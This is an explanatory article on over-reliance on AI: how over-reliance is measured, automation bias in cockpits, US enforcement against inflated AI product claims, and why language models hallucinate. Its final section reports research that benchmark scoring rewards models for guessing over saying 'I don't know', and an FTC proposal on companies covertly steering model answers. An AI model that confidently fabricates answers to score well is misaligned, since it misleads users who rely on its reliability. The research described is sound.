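# Over-reliance on AI and inflated claims about it, compared with belief in psychics, experts and prophets

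## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A lawyer who files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up has over-relied on it. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, means rejecting output that is right, as when a doctor overrules a correct AI reading of a scan. Psychologists and engineers studied both mistakes in aircraft cockpits well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

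Critics of today's chatbots often compare their users to a psychic's client, a patient who takes a famous doctor's untested cure, or a follower of a prophet whose predictions keep failing. All of these people believe a source more than its record warrants, and somebody usually profits from it. Whether AI users do the same depends on the particular tool's record at the particular task, which is sometimes very good. The comparison therefore requires a way to measure the gap between how much people trust a source and how reliable it has been.

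Reliability, trust and reliance are different things. Reliability is how often a tool is right on a stated kind of task. Trust is a person's belief about how reliable the tool is. Reliance is whether the person accepts or rejects the tool's output. A chatbot might be right about 99% of European capitals and 60% of one town's parking rules, so a claim about its reliability means little unless it names the task. Trust doesn't fully determine reliance. A student with an essay due in an hour may paste in a chatbot's answer about history even if they think it is often wrong on the subject.

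*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) defines over-reliance and under-reliance as above. Both can be measured as rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that a person rejects. Because the rates have different denominators, one person can do badly on both. For example, someone who accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart.

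Most recent research on over-reliance studies language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text and the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model builds its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far, and its false sentences read as fluently as its true ones. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) notes that users find hallucinations hard to detect because the answers are so convincing and human-like. Users have also usually asked because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of the reply. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers would help them, since these track its accuracy to some degree. But chatbots don't normally display these probabilities, so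 users have only the wording to go on (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*). Users can't check everything either. Yazan and colleagues cite a count in which 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking, and a user who looked all of them up would have little reason to ask the chatbot.

### From ELIZA to the cockpit

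People trusted conversational programs long before the programs could do much. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which many historians count as the first chatbot. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how it works. The program scans the typed sentence for a keyword, uses a template to split the sentence around it, and puts the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "I am very unhappy these days", it can match "I am", keep the rest without analysing it, and print a question about how long the user has been very unhappy these days. Weizenbaum compares this to a foreigner with a good ear who has caught only the first two words and wants to seem sympathetic. If the sentence has no keyword, the program prints a content-free remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

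The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum picked this setting because a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about its subject. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies that assumption, along with the background knowledge and insight he credits to the therapist.

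People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, students and colleagues confessed personal problems to the program while he watched, and they still felt a sense of intimacy with it after he explained that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. A lecture slide, the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, adds that therapists proposed automated therapy programs and that some people thought ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language.

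These are anecdotes, and nobody collected any counts. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum had intended to, since he built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines and his 1966 paper sketches experiments that would degrade the program's performance step by step to find the point where people stop believing in it. He never ran them. ELIZA also gave no information that could be right or wrong, so nobody could have measured an over-reliance rate. The episode does show that trust can grow without any reliability to justify it, and that explaining how a program works may not reduce that trust.

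Researchers first measured rates of over-reliance in studies of aircraft automation, where they could plant an error and see who followed it. They called the tendency to follow an automated aid, and to miss whatever the aid misses, automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives its details. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments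 were always accurate, so the students could have caught every error by glancing at those instruments.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average, an over-reliance rate of 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

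The aid's announcements and its directives were each correct 94% of the time, but the students' guesses averaged about 81% and 82%. They trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted, yet still followed most of its mistakes. A survey that measured only trust would have classed them as sceptics. Skitka did find that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that handing over the job matters as well as their opinion of the tool.

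Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. They wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers make it hard to defend the shutdowns on the ground that a fire is worse than a lost engine.

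By then engineers already had names for errors in both directions. In a 1997 paper on humans and automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse", as when operators switch off an alarm that has given too many false warnings. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See set out what people should aim for instead. According to Ryser and colleagues' summary, Lee and See distinguish trust that exceeds what the system can do, trust that falls short of it, and calibrated trust, which matches it. On this view, whether people should trust AI more or less depends on how much they already trust it and what the system can do.

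Experiments on advice from algorithms have also produced mixed results. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compare the two best-known findings. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found "algorithm aversion", in which people trusted a computer less than would be rational. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found "algorithm appreciation", in which people favoured a computer's advice over a human's. These findings are probably less contradictory than their names suggest. Dietvorst's volunteers avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster. Most of Logg's volunteers were told where the advice came from but saw no mistakes. Appreciation is sensible when the algorithm is the better adviser, but it becomes over-reliance when people follow the algorithm's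 advice even though it is wrong.

### Counting reliance and scoring confidence

Researchers usually measure reliance on a chatbot by controlling when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each participant, three of those answers were right and three were wrong, arranged at random. The researchers recorded how often the person's final choice agreed with the chatbot when it was right and when it was wrong, and found both over-reliance and under-reliance.

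A person who agrees with the chatbot's wrong answer may have picked it anyway, so agreement doesn't prove that he accepted the advice. That is a real possibility here, since the researchers deliberately chose the most common misleading answer. One remedy is a comparison group without the aid. Skitka's figure for missed events is convincing because unaided students missed almost none of them. Another remedy is to record each person's answer before and after the advice, as Jones and colleagues do. Over-reliance rates from experiments with different designs therefore can't be compared directly, and a rate with no baseline is probably too high.

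Trust has to be measured separately, by asking people how likely they think it is that a given answer is right and comparing their estimates with the facts. The estimates are judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so if someone is well calibrated, 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

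The standard score for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Steyvers and colleagues sort the answers into M bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with bigger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. Suppose a user rates her confidence in each of 100 AI answers. She is 95% confident in 60 of them, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 70% confident in the other 40, of which 32 (also 80%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. A perfect score is 0. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the ECE doesn't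 show that she was overconfident about the first 60 answers and underconfident about the other 40.

For discrimination the usual score is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has received more confidence than a wrong answer picked at random:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\text{number of pairs in which the right answer got more confidence}}{R\times W}$$

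R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, so R × W is the number of ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose three right answers got 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers got 70% and 50%, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher percentage in every pair except 60% and 70%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair usually counts as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

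A user can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a user who says "80%" for every answer has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. She knows how accurate the tool is overall but can't tell which answers to doubt. Real users also seem to have trouble with this. When Steyvers and colleagues showed people multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, along with the model's explanations, people's confidence had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.75 for the model's own internal probabilities.

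### Why less over-reliance can mean a worse result

Users need to discriminate between right and wrong AI answers because doubting the AI can also lower their score. Take an AI that is right on 80 of 100 questions. A user who accepts every answer scores 80 and has an over-reliance rate of 100%, because they accept all 20 wrong answers. A more careful user accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and replaces the other 8 with wrong ones. She also rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and corrects 6 of those. Her over-reliance rate is only 50%, but her score is 72 + 6 = 78, which is lower than the first user's because she lost 8 right answers and corrected only 6 wrong ones.

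She wasn't doubting at random, either. More than half of her 18 rejections were justified, in a set where only a fifth of the answers were wrong. If one treats "accept" as high confidence and "reject" as low, her AUC is 0.70, well above what Steyvers's volunteers managed. It still wasn't enough. Doubt helps only when it falls on the wrong answers, and each stray doubt costs more as the tool improves, because there are more right answers to hit and fewer wrong ones to fix. If the same user keeps her habits (rejecting 10% of right answers and half of wrong ones, and repairing 60% of the wrong ones she rejects), this is what happens with better and worse tools:

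| AI's right answers out of 100 | Score from accepting everything | Careful user's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 80 | 80 | 78 |
| 95 | 95 | 87 |

So the same person's checks are useful when the system is poor and get in the way when it is good. These sums assume that all mistakes are equally serious. If an uncaught error means a wrong drug dose and a needless rejection means a phone call to the pharmacist, halving over-reliance is worth far more than two points. The sums also assume that she has to answer every question, though in practice she could sometimes leave one open.

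Skitka's cockpit experiment is a real case of this arithmetic. Over all 100 events, students with the aid got 88.67 right on average, and students without it got 83.68. The aided students got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was correct, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it wasn't. The summary of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid out-performed people with it, and Aviation Today drew the same conclusion, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed. Still, the aided students did barely better than the 88 they would have scored by always following the aid, even though they had perfectly accurate gauges to check it against.

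People who rightly doubt an AI's answer may still not know the correct one. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who mostly lacked expertise answered each question after seeing the response of GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. They went along with the model 82% of the time. The answers they overruled were right 39% of the time, compared with around 50% for the models' answers overall, so they were doubting roughly the right ones. But the answers they gave instead were right 33% of the time.

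## How claims about AI products are inflated

Few users of an AI tool can measure its reliability themselves, so their first estimate usually comes from the company selling it, which gains if the estimate is too high. Overclaiming means stating that a product or model can do more than the evidence shows, whether or not the speaker knows it. AI washing is overclaiming to customers or investors by presenting something as AI when it isn't, or as better AI than it is.

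Some of the best evidence comes from US enforcement cases, because investigators can demand a company's internal records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, started more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). Most of the companies described below settled, so the accounts of what they did come largely from the government. The cases also can't show how common overclaiming is, since regulators choose which companies to pursue.

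### What a seller must be able to show

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone.

The main exception is puffery, which covers boasts so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers don't take them as fact. Workado, an Arizona company that sold a program for detecting AI-written text, called it one of the most trusted in the industry, which is close to puffery. The same advertising said the detector was 98.3% accurate, and a buyer would reasonably assume that somebody had measured that. The FTC's charge concerned the accuracy figure.

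Sellers also need evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The Workado settlement requires evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). A company that advertises 98% accuracy on a guess has broken the rule even if the guess turns out to be right. Sincere enthusiasm is therefore a poor defence, and the FTC can win without running its own tests.

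Statements about the future are harder to assess. Fleischaker advises companies that saying "we are working on" a feature may carry different legal risk from saying the product already has it, which requires evidence from the current product. The National Advertising Division, an advertising industry review body whose decisions aren't legally binding, has found companies blurring this distinction by marketing AI features they hadn't released. It has also criticised demonstrations that show performance the product can't sustain, and productivity figures based on users' impressions of how much time they saved.

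### Human workers presented as AI

Nate was a shopping app that promised to let people "skip the checkout". A user could tap "buy" in the app, and Nate's AI would supposedly complete the order on the shop's website. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused Nate's former chief executive, Albert Saniger, of defrauding investors (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, Saniger had bought the technology from another company and it was never able to complete purchases consistently. According to Website Planet, contractors in the Philippines and Romania placed the orders by hand.

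Prosecutors put the app's real automation rate at "effectively zero percent". They say Saniger knew this, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and told employees to keep the rate secret. According to the indictment, as quoted by GMA Network, he explained the secrecy by calling the rate a trade secret.

Nate's shoppers got their sneakers, but its hidden use of human workers concealed the cost of each order, which matters far more to an investor than to a customer. Software can place a million more orders for little extra money, while a company that relies on typists has to keep hiring them. So a product can work well for its users and still be a fraud on its investors, and good customer reviews wouldn't have exposed this one. In 2022, three years before the charges, the news site The Information reported that Nate was using human labour.

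Presto Automation sold a product that did contain AI, a speech-recognition system called Presto Voice that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found in an order that Presto had misled them in two ways. Presto didn't disclose that until September 2022 all of the units in restaurants ran on another company's technology. It also said the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed a person to step in.

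*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes "Active Listening", which three companies marketed as an AI system that picked up conversations from people's smart devices and targeted them with local advertisements. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. The companies were buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. The largest of the three agreed to pay $880,000, and the other two $25,000 each. The companies had also said that consumers agreed to let their devices listen, so the false claim made the product sound more invasive than it was.

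### Accuracy figures from the wrong test

Workado's 98.3% figure came from a real test, but the test covered only academic text. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the company's AI detector to a free model that students in Norway built for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and named it an "academic detector". Workado, which ran no tests of its own, put the model on its website, charged up to $49 a month for unlimited use, and told customers it was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. It also advertised the detector for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the only AI-written text the students had used was from ChatGPT.

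The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. The FTC's press release gave the second figure, rounded to 53%, as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and the agency's director of consumer protection said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

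That comparison is unfair to the detector. Suppose the students got both figures by testing it on 100 AI texts and 100 human ones. It would catch 53 of the AI texts. To be right on 74.5% of all 200, it would have to be right on about 96 of the human texts, wrongly flagging only about 4. A coin toss would wrongly flag about 50. About 93% of the texts the detector flagged (53 of 57) would be AI-written, but so would about a third of the texts it cleared.

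The FTC doesn't give the real mixture, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why one accuracy figure isn't enough. A marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would pass as human got false reassurance almost half the time. A student accused of cheating needs to know how often the detector flags human work, and neither the 98% nor the 53% figure measures that. Workado presented such errors as a strength, telling customers the tool was so good that it would flag human writing if it sounded robotic. Still, the advertised figure was far too high however it is interpreted. Unlike the press release, the complaint limits the coin-toss comparison to checking AI-generated text.

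Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, made a much bolder claim about riskier software, which summarizes hospital patients' records for the staff treating them. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to whole summaries, 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 with a severe error.

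A rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. If reviewers check n summaries at random and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support the claim, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. They would also need a definition of "severe" that different reviewers would apply in the same way.

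The public record doesn't establish whether Pieces's figure was wrong. The Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that an investigation had found the company's claims deceptive, but described the figures only as "likely inaccurate" and, as reported, gave no competing rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty, and accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement. It agreed to explain its measurements more clearly and to tell customers how the product could cause harm. Of the two accuracy cases, only Workado's includes test results that contradict the advertising.

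### A robot lawyer and a guaranteed income

DoNotPay advertised a narrow tool as if it could do all of a lawyer's work. The company started with a chatbot that helped people contest parking tickets, a task with fairly few variations. It later marketed "the world's first robot lawyer", claiming it would let customers "sue for assault without a lawyer" and replace the entire legal industry. According to the FTC, the company never tested whether its chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and it did not hire or retain any attorneys. One feature promised to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, which at best identifies the website to check.

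A person who believes DoNotPay's documents are as good as a lawyer's has less reason to check them, or to pay for an hour of professional advice when the stakes are high. Many of its customers couldn't have afforded a lawyer, and for them a mediocre document might have been better than none, which would be a reasonable argument for selling the service as a cheap form-filler. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. The settlement doesn't forbid the company to claim that its service is as good as a lawyer if it has the evidence.

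Sellers of "business opportunities" promise money instead of a skill. In a March 2025 complaint, the FTC accused Click Profit of charging people tens of thousands of dollars for online stores that AI would supposedly make profitable, and it put their losses at about $14 million. Later that year the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, which sold coaching, access to its software, and licences to resell its services. Its main product was a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The company told buyers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months. The FTC says many customers ended up in debt, with losses of up to $250,000.

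These schemes use AI to make an old promise believable. If software could reliably make a $50,000 store return far more than that, its owners would do better to open stores themselves, just as a psychic who knew the lottery numbers wouldn't need to sell them. When a buyer asks where the profits come from, the seller can say that the AI finds them, and the buyer can't inspect the AI. AI's real successes elsewhere make that explanation sound plausible.

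The sellers also interfered with the evidence that buyers would normally use. Air AI promised full refunds to customers who didn't earn a set amount, typically two or three times what they had paid. Such a guarantee suggests the seller has seen the product work, but the FTC says the company rarely honoured it. Ascend Ecom, which the FTC accuses of defrauding customers of at least $25 million, allegedly pressed customers to change or delete bad reviews and threatened to withhold its promised buyback from those who had posted them. Bratislav Rozenfeld renamed his business from Passive Scaling to FBA Machine after customers demanded refunds and sued, so people who looked up the new name would have found no history of failure.

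### A result announced before anyone had checked it

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5, then the company's leading model, had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. These are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which experts have failed to solve for decades. Weil was relying on a website that lists the problems as open or solved. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, replied that the announcement was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

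The work was useful, because OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find papers so obscure that Bloom had missed them when cataloguing the problems. But Weil presented finding a proof in the literature as evidence of skill at mathematics, when it is evidence of skill at searching. Like Workado, he turned a real result on one task into a claim about a harder one. An email to Bloom before the announcement would probably have prevented the mistake.

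By January 2026, AI systems were producing new solutions to open Erdős problems. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, described one of these problems, number 728, as solved more or less autonomously. The October mistake was therefore poor evidence of what AI would soon be able to do. Weil's post was still false when he made it, and later results don't change that. The FTC likewise asks what evidence a seller has at the time of a claim.

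### Which of these were scams

The FTC Act doesn't use the term "scam." In ordinary use, a seller runs a scam by making a claim they know is false or unsupported in order to get money, and leaving the buyer worse off. A company can lose an FTC deception case without having run a scam, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. Criminal wire fraud does require that intent, but prosecutors don't have to show that victims lost money, so an executive can commit it even if the investors end up making a profit.

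The charges against Saniger include all three elements. Prosecutors say that he knew the automation rate and hid it, that he used the false claim to raise money, and that investors suffered "near total losses". He faced up to 40 years in prison on the two counts. The charges are accusations, but if the indictment's account of the dashboard is right, enthusiasm can't explain his conduct, because a founder who believed that the AI worked would have had no reason to hide its automation rate.

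The business-opportunity sellers probably belong in the same group, though the evidence of what they knew is less direct. For a few months, a seller might honestly but wrongly believe that customers will make money. Once refund requests arrive, a seller who refuses them and keeps promising the same profits knows that the product doesn't do what the advertising says. Rozenfeld's change of name and Ascend's alleged threats over reviews also suggest that the sellers knew. The customers' losses are large and easy to count.

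Workado and DoNotPay are harder to classify. Workado took its figure from test results that also included the much lower scores. Its staff may have chosen the flattering number deliberately, or they may not have read or understood the rest, and the FTC didn't have to determine which. DoNotPay never ran the comparison needed to check its claim. Both companies charged customers on the basis of claims they hadn't established, which is worse than an honest mistake, but neither case shows that the company knew its claim was false. The typical customer also lost a subscription fee rather than their savings, although a bad legal document or a false accusation of cheating could do far more harm.

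The SEC found that Presto misled investors, but not that anyone set out to cheat them. It charged the company under a provision that requires only negligence and imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and financial condition. Pieces disputes that its figures were wrong, so calling it a scam would go well beyond the evidence.

Weil's announcement looks like an error rather than a lie. OpenAI benefits when people think its models are brilliant, which may help explain why nobody checked. But a lie would have been a strange choice, because anyone who looked up the problems could discover the mistake, and the person best placed to notice it ran the website the claim relied on. As far as is known, nobody paid any money because of the claim.

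Inflated claims also harm honest companies. Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney in the Nate case, said this kind of deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". Customers who paid for a robot lawyer that failed may likewise reject a good legal tool later, so inflated claims can lead to under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

### US enforcement to late 2026

The FTC announced its first coordinated set of these cases, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration promised to remove obstacles to AI, and in its July 2025 action plan it told the agency to review past orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Under its new leadership, the FTC still pursued false claims, filing the Click Profit and Air AI cases and completing the Workado settlement. Fleischaker notes that many of the recent cases concern claims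 made to other businesses, so a seller can't assume that corporate buyers are expected to look after themselves. Pursuing false statements about AI is also a priority for the SEC, which brought its first such cases, against investment advisers, in 2024.

The order that the FTC did undo concerned a different problem, AI-generated customer reviews. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that wrote them. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the feature added specific details the user hadn't supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews with it. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the two remaining commissioners voted to cancel that agreement, and the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the reasons.

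The commissioners' argument depends on what Rytr knew. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies them with deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that customers will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found that the original complaint established none of these. It didn't allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, had argued in dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. The comparison is a little generous to Rytr, since its tool, unlike a pencil, can invent the details of a hotel stay. But Rytr hadn't lied about what its product could do. In the order, the agency says it will keep pursuing companies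 that lie about what their products can do, and cites DoNotPay as an example.

In July 2026 the FTC published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It is less relevant to accuracy than it sounds, because it deals with companies that deliberately steer a model's answers towards an undisclosed goal. The FTC reasons that AI companies have marketed their systems as tools for getting the best available answer, so a customer who gets an answer distorted to serve an ideology has been misled. A company can protect itself by telling users clearly about the steering, but not in the fine print. The FTC (2026) also suggests that federal law overrides state laws that push companies into such steering, and it names Colorado's AI act.

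Ordinary hallucinations generally fall outside the proposal, as Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, points out. A chatbot that invents a court case because of the limits of the technology isn't being steered. DiResta adds an exception that repeats the Workado rule: a company may still deceive people if it misrepresents how often its system gets things wrong. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026) notes that the proposal isn't a rule and creates no new duties. Another law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, observes in *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical, and that the exception is a conventional case about a misleading claim that conversational AI could replace human workers. Public comments closed on July 31, and the Federal Register entry for the proposal lists no effective date.

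Victims often recover very little even when these cases succeed. The Air AI settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it and required $50,000 because the company and its operators couldn't pay. That is less than 0.3% of the judgment and a fifth of what a single customer may have lost. The settlement also protects future buyers by banning the operators from selling business opportunities.

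### Claims that held up, and one that was too low

A dramatic claim from an AI company can also be true. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in the model's ability to hack software. Calling a product too dangerous for general release also advertises it, so there was reason to be suspicious. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in the ability to find flaws was unclear.

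The evidence that the AI could exploit flaws was much stronger than the evidence that it could find them. A reader who dismissed the announcement as marketing would have missed a real danger, but the evidence hadn't established all of its claims about finding flaws.

Companies can also claim too little. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and said it understated how far AI was speeding up the company's research. A company has less reason to exaggerate in a risk report than in an advertisement, because a high figure invites calls for more safeguards or a slower pace. METR's finding doesn't establish that Anthropic chose the lower estimate for that reason, but readers who routinely discount what an AI company says about its own progress would have ended up further from the truth in this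 case.

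## Why a fluent answer is believed

People who use a chatbot see far more of its answers than of its advertising, and the answers nearly always read well, whether or not they are true. Before a reader can believe a false answer, the model must give one instead of declining to answer, and the reader must take the good writing as a sign that the content is right.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered all three times, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

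They trace such errors to both stages of training. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to imitate an enormous collection of text. Even if every sentence in the collection were true, the model would still produce false ones, because not everything in text follows a pattern. The model can learn spelling because its rules recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no rule, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. If someone's birthday appears only once, in an obituary for example, the model may learn what a sentence about a birthday looks like without learning the date.

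The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. A language model can sit this test if one counts it as accepting any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Its error rate when it writes then has a lower limit that depends on its error rate on the test:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{writing}}\;\ge\;2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

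|V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. Their ratio is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. So if a model does no better than a coin toss at recognising some set of birthdays (a test error of 0.5), it will get nearly all of them wrong when it has to write them.

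For facts without a pattern, this leads to a rule of thumb that the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect many others he hasn't seen.

Hallucination is still avoidable. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. In post-training, the second stage, developers adjust how a model responds, and they could teach it to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing so.

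Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it guesses every time, it will score about 30 and make about 70 false statements. If it always answers "I don't know", it will make no false statements but score 0 and rank lower. A fortune-teller whose clients forget the wrong predictions has the same reason to name a date.

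Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked mark answers this way. The tenth uses a graded scale, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, did. Pick a confidence threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering beats "I don't know" when

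$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9. The 30% guess that previously gained 0.3 points on average now loses an average of 0.4 points at the lowest of these penalties and 6 at the highest. Each question would state the penalty so that the model could use it to determine whether to answer.

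The part about pretraining is a mathematical result. The part about scoring is a weaker argument from incentives, because a test that rewards guessing doesn't prove that developers trained their models to guess. But there is evidence that guessing doesn't depend only on how much a model knows. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, compared two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of the questions, while Gemma hallucinated on 59%. GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions, which is safe but rather unhelpful.

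### How often current models guess

The largest current models also differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

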